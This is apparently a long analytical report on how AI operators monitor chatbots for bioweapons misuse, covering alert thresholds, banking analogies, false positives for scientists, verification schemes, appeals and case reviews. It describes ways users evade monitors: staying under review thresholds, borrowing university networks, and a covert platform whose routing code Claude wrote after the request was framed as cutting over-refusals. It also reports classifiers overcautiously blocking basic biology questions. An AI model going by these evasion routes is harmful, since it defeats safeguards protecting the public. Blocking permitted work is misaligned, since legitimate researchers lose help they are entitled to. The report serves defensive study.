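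Redwood Research proposes setting the threshold by how many queries experts can read. If they can read only the most suspicious 0.1%, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.1%, and the operator chooses the monitor that catches the most attackers at that rate. Redwood Research assumes a separate biology service with identity checks and higher prices. On a general chatbot with 100 million exchanges a day, 0.1% would be 100,000 cases a day.

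With a daily quota, reviewers read harmless conversations to fill it on a quiet day, and a dangerous case may fall just below the cut-off on a busy one. A fixed score threshold avoids these problems but makes the workload unpredictable. An operator could use a quota for routine cases and have someone review every case above a fixed score, whatever the backlog.

Redwood Research proposes separate thresholds for blocking and review. In one version, human experts audit the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, while the system refuses the most suspicious 2% or sends them to a weaker model. The system could also pause users who have many queries waiting for an auditor, so that a backlog doesn't give them more time to use the model. The AI company would change these settings if attackers turned out to be more common than expected. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into weapons attempts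 using the company's models, the company would shut down the biology service or spend substantially more on catching misuse.

Operators can save computing power in a similar way. The Google paper describes a cascade with two cut-offs on the probe's score. The system clears everything below the lower one, flags everything above the upper one and sends only the cases in between to a language model. Widening the gap between the cut-offs uses more computing power, but fewer cases then depend on the probe alone.

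### What banks have learned

Banks have faced these problems on a much larger scale. US law requires them to monitor transactions and to file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime that meets a minimum dollar amount. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a similar system for biological design software. Signals would accumulate until they triggered a review, and only a person could decide to suspend a user.

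The best figures on the yield of bank alerts are old. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a report by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 large banks on their 2017 alerts. The banks reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4% of reports led to one. If that rate held at all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry.

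The banks had an interest in showing that the rules were wasteful, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. But an inquiry doesn't prove a crime either, so the share of alerts that exposed a crime could be higher or lower. Sanctions screening is closer to the weapons problem, because its targets are so rare. The survey's median rate of true matches for it was 0.00004%, or four in 10 million.

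Banks now file even more reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury bureau that collects them, counts 4.8 million. Of these, 636 reports named subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme, about one in 7,500. This ratio gives a sense of how rare the most serious cases are, but it doesn't measure precision, because most reports concern other crimes.

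Bank filings seem to help more with existing investigations than with starting new ones. The criminal investigation arm of the IRS (2026), the US tax authority, found bank filings on the main subject in almost 89% of its investigations, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. An AI operator might likewise learn more from a weak signal once other evidence has pointed to the same user. To do so, it would have to keep signals that fell below the threshold for review, which would reduce users' privacy.

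A full review can also take longer than planners expect. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* gives the banks' estimate as 21.41 hours per report and FinCEN's as 1.98. In the invented case, a first look at all 108 alerts takes 54 hours, at half an hour each. If 10 of them needed a full report at the banks' rate, those reports would take another 214 hours, about four times as long.

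Banks also struggle to improve their thresholds because they rarely learn what happened to their reports. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), from GAO, the congressional audit office, found that law enforcement agencies usually didn't track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN couldn't tell the banks. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no complete government-wide data on the results of investigations. FinCEN had surveyed agencies about its services, but only 2% to 10% responded. An AI operator will have the same difficulty if it refers a user to the police and hears nothing more.

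Penalties can also push thresholds down. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025. If a bank fears a fine for missing a crime but loses little by filing an unnecessary report, it has good reason to over-report. In 2026, FinCEN proposed rules that would let banks focus on higher risks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Washington had measured success "by the volume of paperwork". *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) describes a debate over whether the rules would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. A law that punished AI companies only for missed attacks could lead them to over-report too.

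### What operators disclose

Operators have published some figures for automated screening, such as Anthropic's escalation and refusal rates and OpenAI's recall target for its topic classifier. They say much less about how they review accounts. OpenAI, for example, does not publish the risk level at which an account goes to deeper review.

OpenAI cites security as its reason. It describes the safeguards section of the GPT-6 Astra system card as a public summary of an internal report, which also contains information that could help attackers. Its safety advisers and leadership used the full report in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

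A user who knew that five flagged queries in a month led to a review could stop at four. Criminals do something similar in banking. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals who know the limit split large sums into smaller ones. Banks respond by adding up each customer's transactions over a day and looking for signs of splitting. Suspected splitting accounted for 18% of alerts at the surveyed banks that recorded alerts by type.

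An operator has more reason to keep its review threshold secret than its blocking threshold. Users can see when the system blocks an answer, so a patient attacker can work out roughly where the blocking threshold lies, but users normally can't see when their account enters a review queue.

Outsiders can't judge a monitor without some information about its alerts and reviews. A low refusal rate doesn't show whether reviewers are overwhelmed, and a large number of suspensions could mean that the operator caught many attackers or punished many scientists. Operators could publish how many alerts they raised, how many a person reviewed, how long the reviews took and how many led to suspensions that were later reversed. An attacker could learn little from these totals about how many questions are safe to ask.

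Publishing very small numbers is risky because reporting one confirmed case in a quarter might warn the person involved. Operators could delay those figures or combine them over a year. They could also show exact thresholds to independent evaluators in confidence, as OpenAI did with its detailed attack scenarios.

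## Sparing legitimate researchers

False alarms fall unevenly on users. Anthropic's finished classifier system refuses only 0.05% of live queries, so someone who uses Claude to plan meals may never be blocked. But that average would barely change if a few thousand virologists were each blocked every day. Google's cyber probe suggests how large the gap can be, since it flagged harmless questions that resembled attacks about ten times as often as ordinary prompts.

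OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

### Whom the false alarms affect

| User | Why a monitor may flag them |
|---|---|
| Virologist | Growing or altering a virus takes similar steps whether the aim is a vaccine or a weapon |
| Toxicologist | Working out how a poison injures the body means asking about doses and effects |
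| Biosafety officer | The job covers storage, handling and accidental release, so the questions span several stages of a weapons effort |
| Student | The questions are broad, and the account has little history to put them in context |
| Novelist | A character may have a harmful purpose, which the writer describes openly |
| Software developer | Encoded data can resemble an attempt to disguise a request |

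Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, warns that encoded text, the long identifiers programmers use to label versions of their code, and very complicated instructions can set off the weapons filters. The classifiers react to these features because they are common in jailbreaks, even when the content is innocent and, as in the developer's case, has nothing to do with biology.

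Anthropic counts a block as a false positive when a classifier fires on content outside the scope that the company has set. By this definition, blocking a patient's question about a blood test is a false positive, but blocking a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus is not, because Anthropic has chosen to withhold dual-use virology from Fable 5. A false-positive rate based on harmlessness would include both blocks, since both people are harmless.

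Better training can help the patient, but the researcher needs Anthropic to change its policy or make an exception. A company can therefore truthfully report far fewer false positives while professional biologists notice no difference.

### Claude Fable 5's restrictions

Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company expected many false positives, but said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users with no interest in biology. In the launch announcement, Anthropic described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal".

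Complaints began at once. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, collected tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which the classifier reacted to the question "What are mitochondria" and to simple questions about cancer, prions and mRNA vaccines. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling complained that it was triggered almost as soon as a new session began in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* also describes a backlash among AI researchers. These reports show what kinds of question triggered the classifier, but not how often, because people publish the absurd cases.

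Users whose prompts were blocked on Fable 5 usually still got an answer, though a weaker one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, explains that classifiers screened each prompt before it reached the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. In other cases the system could refuse outright. By August the substitute for biology prompts was Opus 5.

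Rerouting does little harm to a student who asks about mitochondria, since the older model can answer well. It harms a scientist more, because the hard problems they wanted Fable 5 for are the ones most likely to be rerouted. It can also make the record of an experiment unclear. Claude Code noted the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. A biologist running a long analysis would have had to do the same.

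Users can at least work around a redirection they can see. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic redirected biology requests openly but hid a separate restriction on the development of advanced AI models. After complaints, the company agreed to make that restriction visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A researcher who doesn't know about a restriction may blame the model or their own question, and won't report a false positive.

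### What the 85% figure measures

Anthropic announced on 7 August 2026 that it had cut "biology-related fallbacks" by about 85% across its products, according to its own tests. A fallback is a switch to the weaker model. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

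Much of the improvement came from narrowing what Anthropic calls a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier blocks because they are close to dual-use work. The margin was very wide at launch. After the update, users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and doctors could get more help with clinical tasks. The restrictions on dual-use research stayed in place, so virologists and drug developers still got answers from Opus 5.

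Anthropic later described the figure a little differently. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, states that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group than all biology-related fallbacks. Suppose the launch version rerouted 1,000 harmless biology requests a day, 900 of them elementary and 100 from professional research. If the update cut the elementary fallbacks by 85% and left the professional ones unchanged, 235 requests a day would still be rerouted, a total reduction of 76.5%, with no improvement for professional researchers.

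| What fell by 85% | Elementary fallbacks left | Professional fallbacks left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology fallbacks | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Elementary fallbacks only | 135 | 100 | 235 |

The professionals gain nothing in either row. Their share of all fallbacks rises from a tenth to two thirds in the first row and to over 40% in the second.

The figure also doesn't give a false-positive rate, because Anthropic did not publish the number of fallbacks before or after the update. An 85% cut could reduce a rate of 10% to 1.5%, or 1% to 0.15%. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the update made it easier for any dangerous request to get through.

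Safeguards can also interrupt users less often because the developer has changed what it permits. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interruptions per session from its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, partly because it had started letting the model look for software vulnerabilities. That change helped security researchers, but biologists had to wait for an access programme.

### Exempting university networks

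An operator could spare many scientists at once by relaxing its alerts for traffic from universities. Every exchange comes with a network address, and public registers show which addresses belong to universities. The scheme costs almost nothing, could start the same day and requires no forms. It would also cover students, who rarely have the professional record that other schemes require.

Exempting researchers who connect through a university could save reviewers a lot of work. In the invented service with 10 million accounts and 10 attackers, 890 false alerts passed both stages of screening when the stages made the same mistakes, and 800 of those came from scientists whose work resembled weapons work. If 60% of these scientists connect through a university, exempting that 60% would leave 410 false alerts and cut the review time from about 450 hours to about 210.

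But if two of the 10 attackers also used university networks, the system would catch six or seven attackers instead of eight. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes attackers don't react. Attackers who knew about the exemption would have a good reason to find a university connection, and they could get one in several ways.

Conference guests, hospital visitors and students in halls of residence may all appear to the operator to be connecting from the university. Someone on another continent can appear to be on campus by logging in to the university's remote access service, as can someone with a stolen password. Stolen logins are a familiar risk, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

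The exemption would also cover real members of the university who mean harm. OpenAI's testers expected ChatGPT agent to be most helpful to people such as graduate students with laboratory experience. Many of these people work at universities, so the operator would be watching them least closely. An affiliation does not rule out suspicious work either. The virologists who reached Claude through a covert platform had ties to civilian and military institutions, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*.

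The exemption would also miss many legitimate researchers. The researcher who complained about Claude Code worked for a foundation. Others work for companies, hospitals, public health agencies or small charities, and university staff often work from home. If a scientist uses a model through another company's software, the request may come from that company's servers, with nothing linking it to the campus.

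OpenAI's and Anthropic's published access rules describe checks on people and organisations and mention no exemption for university networks. An operator could still have such an exemption, and would have good reason to keep it quiet. But the effort both companies put into verifying applicants suggests they don't consider a university network address enough to show that a user is legitimate.

### Affiliation as one piece of evidence

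Affiliation can still help the operator decide how to respond to an alert. Exempting affiliated users instead removes the alert, so nobody reviews the case, whatever else the user has asked.

Suppose an account that has passed both screening stages in the invented service has a 7.5% chance of being malicious, and that 60% of harmless users at this point have a verified research post, compared with 20% of malicious ones. If this user has such a post, the odds of malice are divided by three and the probability falls to 2.6%. That is further below the 9% at which the operator would suspend the account, but still above the 0.1% at which it would send the case to a reviewer, who can read it without treating the scientist as a suspect.

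If the same user then asks for help hiding a DNA order from the supplier's checks, and malicious users are 100 times as likely as harmless ones to do this, the probability that the user is malicious rises to about 73%. An operator that exempted university users would ignore the request.

A network address should carry less weight than a verified position. If 60% of harmless users and 40% of malicious ones connected through a university, a university address alone would lower the 7.5% only to about 5%. An affiliation can also count against a user when their questions don't fit their stated work.

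### Verifying people and institutions

An operator that wants better evidence than an address can check individuals, rely on institutions to vouch for their staff, or approve whole organisations for trusted access.

| Approach | What the operator relies on | Who misses out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exemption | Network address | Anyone working elsewhere | Anyone can borrow the network |
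| Verified individuals | Identity and credentials | People without formal credentials | The operator has to judge each person itself |
| Vouching institutions | The institution's own vetting | Unaffiliated researchers | Insiders and front institutions |
| Trusted access | Approved organisation, users and purpose | Organisations that can't meet the conditions | Paperwork, delay and insiders |

Of these approaches, only checking individuals is designed to reach independent researchers. Such checks already exist in cybersecurity, where Anthropic offers three tiers of verified access and lets subscribers to its personal plans apply for one of them. They are harder in biology. A security tester can often show a client's permission for a particular job, but a degree in microbiology shows only that the holder is competent, and competence makes a malicious user more dangerous. Independent researchers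 also have no biosafety officer or colleagues who might notice something wrong.

OpenAI has therefore built its biology programmes mainly around organisations. The programmes cover different models, and the terms in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* apply to OpenAI's general-purpose models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats and a named person overseeing access. They must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

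GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, is a separate model for biology, drug discovery and medical research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a subscription does not include access to it. Organisations with business contracts must apply, and only approved users can then use the model. For the 5.5 version, OpenAI limits access to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security and governance.

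Researchers with approval can expect fewer blocks, but may still meet some. OpenAI's special access programme lets its models give vetted institutions more detail in dual-use areas, but the company still blocks weapons-related content and monitors for abuse. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) adds that the company can narrow or withdraw access as circumstances change. The company's biodefence plan also rules out help with dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful.

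Anthropic took longer to loosen Fable's restrictions for biologists. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, and at launch Anthropic gave it only to a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists can now apply for the newest version through its Life Sciences Verification Program. The programme also covers the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, again with safeguards suited to biology work.

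A scientist who gets only one of those cheaper models may lose less capability than the model names suggest. In Anthropic's tests of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. This is only one task, but it suggests that safeguards limit biologists more than the choice of model does for some work. An operator might reasonably give many more scientists a slightly weaker model with suitable safeguards and keep its strongest model for a smaller group.

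Users give up some privacy in exchange for trusted access. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default, so a laboratory that wants fewer blocks normally has to accept that the company can review the laboratory's past prompts.

### A three-tier proposal

Feldman and colleagues propose a scheme in which institutions vouch for users and monitoring continues. They designed it for specialised biology software, such as programs that design proteins, and modelled it on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to identify their clients.

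The first tier controls access. A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms who they are, what they do and whether the proposed use is legitimate. The company hosting the software decides which institutions it trusts and applies stricter standards for riskier tools. Universities, government laboratories, hospitals, charities and companies can qualify. An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as a visiting scholar or an independent researcher, but its standing suffers if that person misuses the tool.

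The second tier screens the software's output, for instance by comparing a generated genetic sequence with those of known pathogens. A reviewer questions a match only if the researcher's stated purpose does not explain it. Someone developing an influenza vaccine may well produce sequences resembling viral proteins, so the reviewer would confirm the purpose and let the work continue. If someone who had registered to study mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the reviewer would look further.

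The third tier compares a researcher's activity over time with their declared purpose, and signals build up until a person reviews the account.

The declared purpose is the part that helps the virologist with the failing experiment. If a monitor has a record of an approved influenza project, it can treat the tenth question about influenza as expected and still flag a question about something unrelated. The declaration deserves more weight than a purpose typed into a chatbot because an institution has checked it and could lose access if it is false.

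A chatbot operator would have to change the scheme before using it. Feldman and colleagues argue that people who have no institution and do no advanced research rarely need tools that could help design a pandemic agent. They contrast these tools with general-purpose chatbots, which have legitimate uses for almost everyone. An operator can't ask every student for a letter from a university, but it could leave basic biology open to all and require vouching only for detailed dual-use help. OpenAI's special access works roughly this way.

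Vouching also moves some of the risk to the institution. Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider could do legitimate work while slowly testing the limits. They consider the scheme most useful against lone attackers. It would be less useful against the sophisticated users targeted by Anthropic's tighter biology restrictions.

### Small and non-Western institutions

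Feldman and colleagues expect little extra friction, because researchers already seek approval for experiments and grants. That is probably true at a large American university with a compliance office. A ten-person company or a provincial hospital may have nobody to run the process, and OpenAI's conditions would be demanding for either. A customer normally has to name someone to watch for insider threats, and to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

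The suggested signs of a trustworthy institution also favour US institutions. They include an institutional biosafety committee, federally funded research, a record of compliance and an existing relationship with the company. A careful laboratory in Kenya or Peru might answer to a different kind of committee, receive no American funding and never have dealt with the company. The proposed exclusion lists come from the US government, and the Commerce Department's Entity List includes some foreign universities. A student at one of these universities could lose access because of work in another department.

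Existing programmes also tilt towards the United States. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is open to laboratories at US universities. Anthropic enrolled the first life scientists for Mythos 5.1 in partnership with the US government and was coordinating with it on wider access, including for international partners. A foreign scientist's access could therefore depend on the US government, to which they would have no way to appeal.

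There are exceptions. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* opens a programme for developers of defensive tools to qualified applicants worldwide. OpenAI has also given GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development. But a well-known international organisation is much easier to verify than a small laboratory, so these examples are weak evidence of how an unknown applicant would fare.

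Operators have reason to be cautious about unfamiliar institutions, which take more work to check and could be fronts. But a laboratory near an outbreak may need help sooner than a distant one with an excellent compliance office, and scientists who can't get approval may turn to models that nobody monitors. An operator could accept foreign biosafety bodies as equivalent to American ones, or let an established laboratory sponsor a newer partner.

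Sponsorship could itself be unfair to legitimate researchers. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk, but an institution that might lose access for all its staff has good reason to refuse anyone it doesn't know, even someone harmless. Feldman and colleagues also propose that companies share lists of excluded users and institutions, so one company's mistake could shut a researcher out of all of them.

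### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Even a well-designed programme will sometimes block the wrong person, who then needs a way to object. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told developers to contact its support team about mistaken blocks and suggested retrying the request on an older model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". Without that reassurance, scientists might stop asking legitimate questions for fear of losing their accounts.

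Procedures for larger decisions are less clear. OpenAI's biology terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and include no appeal process. In *Request access*, the application form for GPT-Rosalind, the company tells organisations only that those it turns down may be eligible later. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals and review times to whoever adopts their scheme.

In a workable appeals process, someone who knows the field and did not make the original decision would review the block by a set deadline, since a laboratory can't delay an experiment indefinitely. The operator could name the category that caused the block, such as high-risk dual use, without revealing the score or the words that contributed most to it. Attackers can appeal too, and detailed explanations would show them where the line is between allowed and blocked queries.

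A successful appeal should also correct the user's record. In the running-score example, routine work kept the virologist's score at 10. If reviewers found half of that work harmless and the operator removed the points, the score would settle at 5. If the operator only unblocked the answers and left the points, the same harmless questions would keep moving the account towards another review.

Reviewers' decisions can then improve the classifier, but training only on their corrections would gradually make it more permissive. Reviewers see mostly what the monitor has flagged, so they find many false positives and few missed attacks. The operator can detect this drift by testing each new version on a fixed set of harmful examples. The operator should also train only on cases that a reviewer has checked, because a persuasive attacker could otherwise use complaints to teach the classifier to accept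 dangerous requests.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often researchers are wrongly blocked. If a system wrongly blocks 1,000 researchers and 2% report it, the operator hears from 20, most likely those with the time and confidence to complain. A random sample of blocked exchanges, sorted by field, would give a better estimate and might show that toxicologists are wrongly blocked much more often than virologists.

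An operator that knows the error rates for each field could set different thresholds. Suppose 1,000 verified virologists each have 20 exchanges a day and the monitor wrongly flags 2% of those exchanges, or 400 a day. A higher threshold for this group might reduce that to 0.5%, or 100 a day, while lowering recall from 90% to 70%. The operator might accept the lower recall because it knows who these users are and can follow their work over time. Applying the same threshold to everyone who mentions virology would be much riskier, since an attacker could then qualify just by using the right vocabulary.

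The adjustment should also depend on the type of help requested. A verified virologist has good reason to ask for advice on growing a virus, so the operator can relax its threshold for dual-use work. Hardly any virologist needs help getting round checks on DNA orders, so the threshold for those requests can stay the same for everyone.

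## Investigating an alert

In the invented service, an account still flagged after two stages of screening had only a 7.5% chance of belonging to an attacker. A reviewer has to find evidence that raises or lowers this probability, usually without being able to question the user.

### Who does the reviewing

At Anthropic, enforcement analysts handle the routine work. They triage alerts, investigate possible violations, document the evidence and deal with urgent cases, according to the company's job advert *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms*. Applicants need experience enforcing an online platform's rules and either a biology-related degree or relevant experience.

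Anthropic's job advert *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* describes a specialist in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats who traces users' behaviour through large datasets, compares it with activity on other platforms and with publicly reported weapons programmes, and helps enforcement staff decide what to do. The company wants deep expertise in chemical defence or biodefence, and prefers applicants with a Top Secret security clearance. Probably few people have all these qualifications. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported 32 openings at Anthropic in July for staff to prevent misuse, including specialists in explosives and nuclear weapons.

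### From the flagged exchange to a judgement

A sensible review starts with the quick checks and stops when one of them explains the alert. In the case of the virologist whose virus won't grow, the monitor flagged the question "What should I change?" and the model's detailed reply. An analyst first reads that exchange and decides whether it belongs in the category the classifier chose. If a block of encoded data or a scene from a novel triggered the alert, the analyst can close it and send the example to the people who train the classifier. Here the classifier was right, because specific advice on rescuing the experiment is high-risk dual use, but this check establishes only what the exchange is about.

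The analyst then reads the rest of the conversation. Earlier messages might describe a vaccine project in convincing detail, or show the user rewording a request that the model had refused. In one of Anthropic's cases outside biology, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. These tasks looked mundane, but the same user also had Claude help write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

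It makes sense to read the conversation before looking up the user. An analyst who knows that the user works at a military institute may mistake a routine laboratory protocol for a threat.

The analyst next checks when the user opened the account, whether the payment details and location fit the user's story, and whether the stated employer does this kind of work. Some users lie about their affiliation. One claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector while drafting plans for an anti-torpedo weapon, but Anthropic concluded that they were associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer.

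When an alert involves a scientist, the useful evidence is often public. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, would want to know several things before linking research to a weapons programme, including the researcher's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the source of funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). A virologist with ten years of published vaccine work is a very different case from one with no public record.

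If doubts remain, an investigator looks for linked accounts. Anthropic found nine accounts belonging to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who checked one at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

A specialist can then answer questions that the analyst can't, such as whether a vaccine project would need a particular step, or whether the model added anything that a competent scientist would not have found in an afternoon's reading. Narrow questions like these work better than asking whether the user seems dangerous, which a microbiologist can't judge any better than anyone else.

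Finally, the reviewer records a judgement, the evidence for it and how sure they are. They should also record what would change their mind, so that a colleague who sees the same account six months later doesn't have to start again. Anthropic does some of this in its published cases. For example, it reported the Russian freelancers' claim that they had received money from the defence ministry, and stated that it could not verify this.

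### How a pile of alerts shrinks

Anthropic had to review a large backlog in 2026 after discovering a gap in its monitoring. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's weapons classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these vendor-staffed platforms, which generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so reviewers had received no alerts.

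Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content.

| Stage of the review | Transcripts left |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 flags a transcript as high risk | 1,197 |
| Staff set aside those from Anthropic's own teams | 440 |
| Staff set aside deliberate red-teaming (authorised attempts to break the safeguards) | 62 |

Staff read all 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations were potentially dual use. Knowing who wrote the prompts and why had been enough to explain about 95% of the flagged transcripts.

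The weak point is the red-teaming label. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A real request for weapons help would then have looked like part of the job. Staff read 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random, and found nothing clearly concerning in those either. But if 34 of the 378 had been genuine misuse, a sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading the other 348 at half an hour each would have taken 174 hours, which seems a modest amount of time to settle the question.

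### Limiting what reviewers see

A dishonest applicant could try to become a reviewer, just as a dishonest contractor could try to get a red-teaming job. Reviewers see the most dangerous material in the log, including answers that the system withheld from the user. Honest reviewers also have reasons to avoid this material, since they can't unlearn a method, and each additional reader might repeat it or store it carelessly.

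Anthropic warns applicants for the investigator's post that they may see sexual, violent or psychologically disturbing content. The advert does not mention any limit on the technical detail they will see.

An operator could fairly easily limit how much hazardous detail an analyst sees when investigating an alert. The analyst would start with the alert's category, the stage of a weapons effort it relates to and a model-written summary, then read the user's own messages, which usually show what the person wanted but not how to do it. The software would hide quantities and instructions in the model's answer until someone gave a reason for opening them, and it would record who opened them. Normally, only a vetted specialist would need to see these details.

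An analyst who sees only a summary can't tell when the summary is wrong, so someone should read the original passages before the company takes any serious action against the user.

### A blocked grant application

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five biological investigations. One began in May, when the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity.

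The evidence suggested that the classifier had stopped every exchange connected with the request, so an operator that cared only about blocking could have closed the case. Anthropic kept investigating because the researchers planned to do the work at a military research institute, though the application gave the impression that they were civilians.

There was a good innocent explanation, since chikungunya has no licensed treatment and similar research could lead to better vaccines and drugs. Koblentz told Gounder that all the pathogens in Anthropic's cases are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He added that the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops.

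Investigators traced one application to the covert platform described earlier, which gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude. The platform's developers had used Claude for their own work through accounts outside its zero data retention service. They referred to academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to the classifier's blocks. A reviewer who looked only at the blocked request would not have learned any of this.

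Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and told the authorities and the other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that sent biology prompts to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the competing model that received the rejected prompts or say whether it answered them.

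Claude refused to help with the application for the chikungunya project, but it also gave editorial help with later documents from the project. These documents emphasised functions that the altered virus had lost rather than gained. The wording may have been a disguise or an accurate description of the experiments. Anthropic inferred only that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

### Bird flu research on weaker models

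Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had spent several weeks using Claude to plan research on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently between humans, so a version that did would be extremely dangerous.

The researcher's concealment added to the suspicion. They were in a country where Anthropic offers no service, connected through rented servers in the United States and used a privacy-focused email provider. However, they worked at a credible institution, and knowing which changes make the virus more dangerous can help scientists spot a natural threat early. Anthropic also worried about laboratory accidents, which can happen even if everyone involved means well.

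The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of research, so the whole project ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired it, on Haiku 4.5. The company considers this a success because the weaker models could give much less help. That is fair, but these models also had weaker safeguards, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with them.

Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical. That seems to understate it, since the help included study design, data analysis and advice on which experiments to prioritise. Still, the company believes that neither model can do biology research at an expert's level, and that the project was at a very early stage.

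This case shows why a reviewer should record several judgements instead of one. Anthropic's wording suggests very different levels of confidence about each question.

| Question | Anthropic's finding | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user get round the location rules? | Yes | High |
| Was the research dual use? | Yes | High |
| Did the group have the virus itself? | Data labels were consistent with this | Moderate |
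| How much did Claude help? | Mostly clerical work | Moderate |
| Did the researcher intend harm? | Anthropic does not assert this | No finding |

If the reviewer had combined all five answers into a single "high risk" label, later readers might have assumed that the last answer was yes.

### Three cases the classifier let through

The remaining cases got past the classifier. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a virus grant application in about an hour, contributing more to it than to any other document in the five cases. The application concerned orthopoxviruses, which include smallpox and mpox, and a state-associated laboratory planned to do the work with live viruses. The application's stated focus on weakening the virus got it past the classifier, and was also the innocent explanation for the work.

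The account looked much more suspicious than the text. Someone had opened it shortly before use with a randomly generated email address, and Anthropic traced logins to infrastructure shared with a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A risk score for the whole account would not have described any single customer, so the reviewer had to separate one customer's hour of work from everyone else's before judging it. Anthropic banned the account, as it did in all five cases.

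In the two cases involving toxins, skilled researchers were studying new compounds that do not spread from person to person. The classifier let most of their work through by design, because it targets novices seeking known weapons.

One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom toxins from several kinds of animal, then a system for optimising their properties. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. That is entirely plausible. Gounder notes that GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, come from research on Gila monster venom. But some of the toxins in the atlas cause paralysis, and related compounds are subject to export controls. International assessments had also raised concerns about weapons applications of this class of toxins in the researcher's location.

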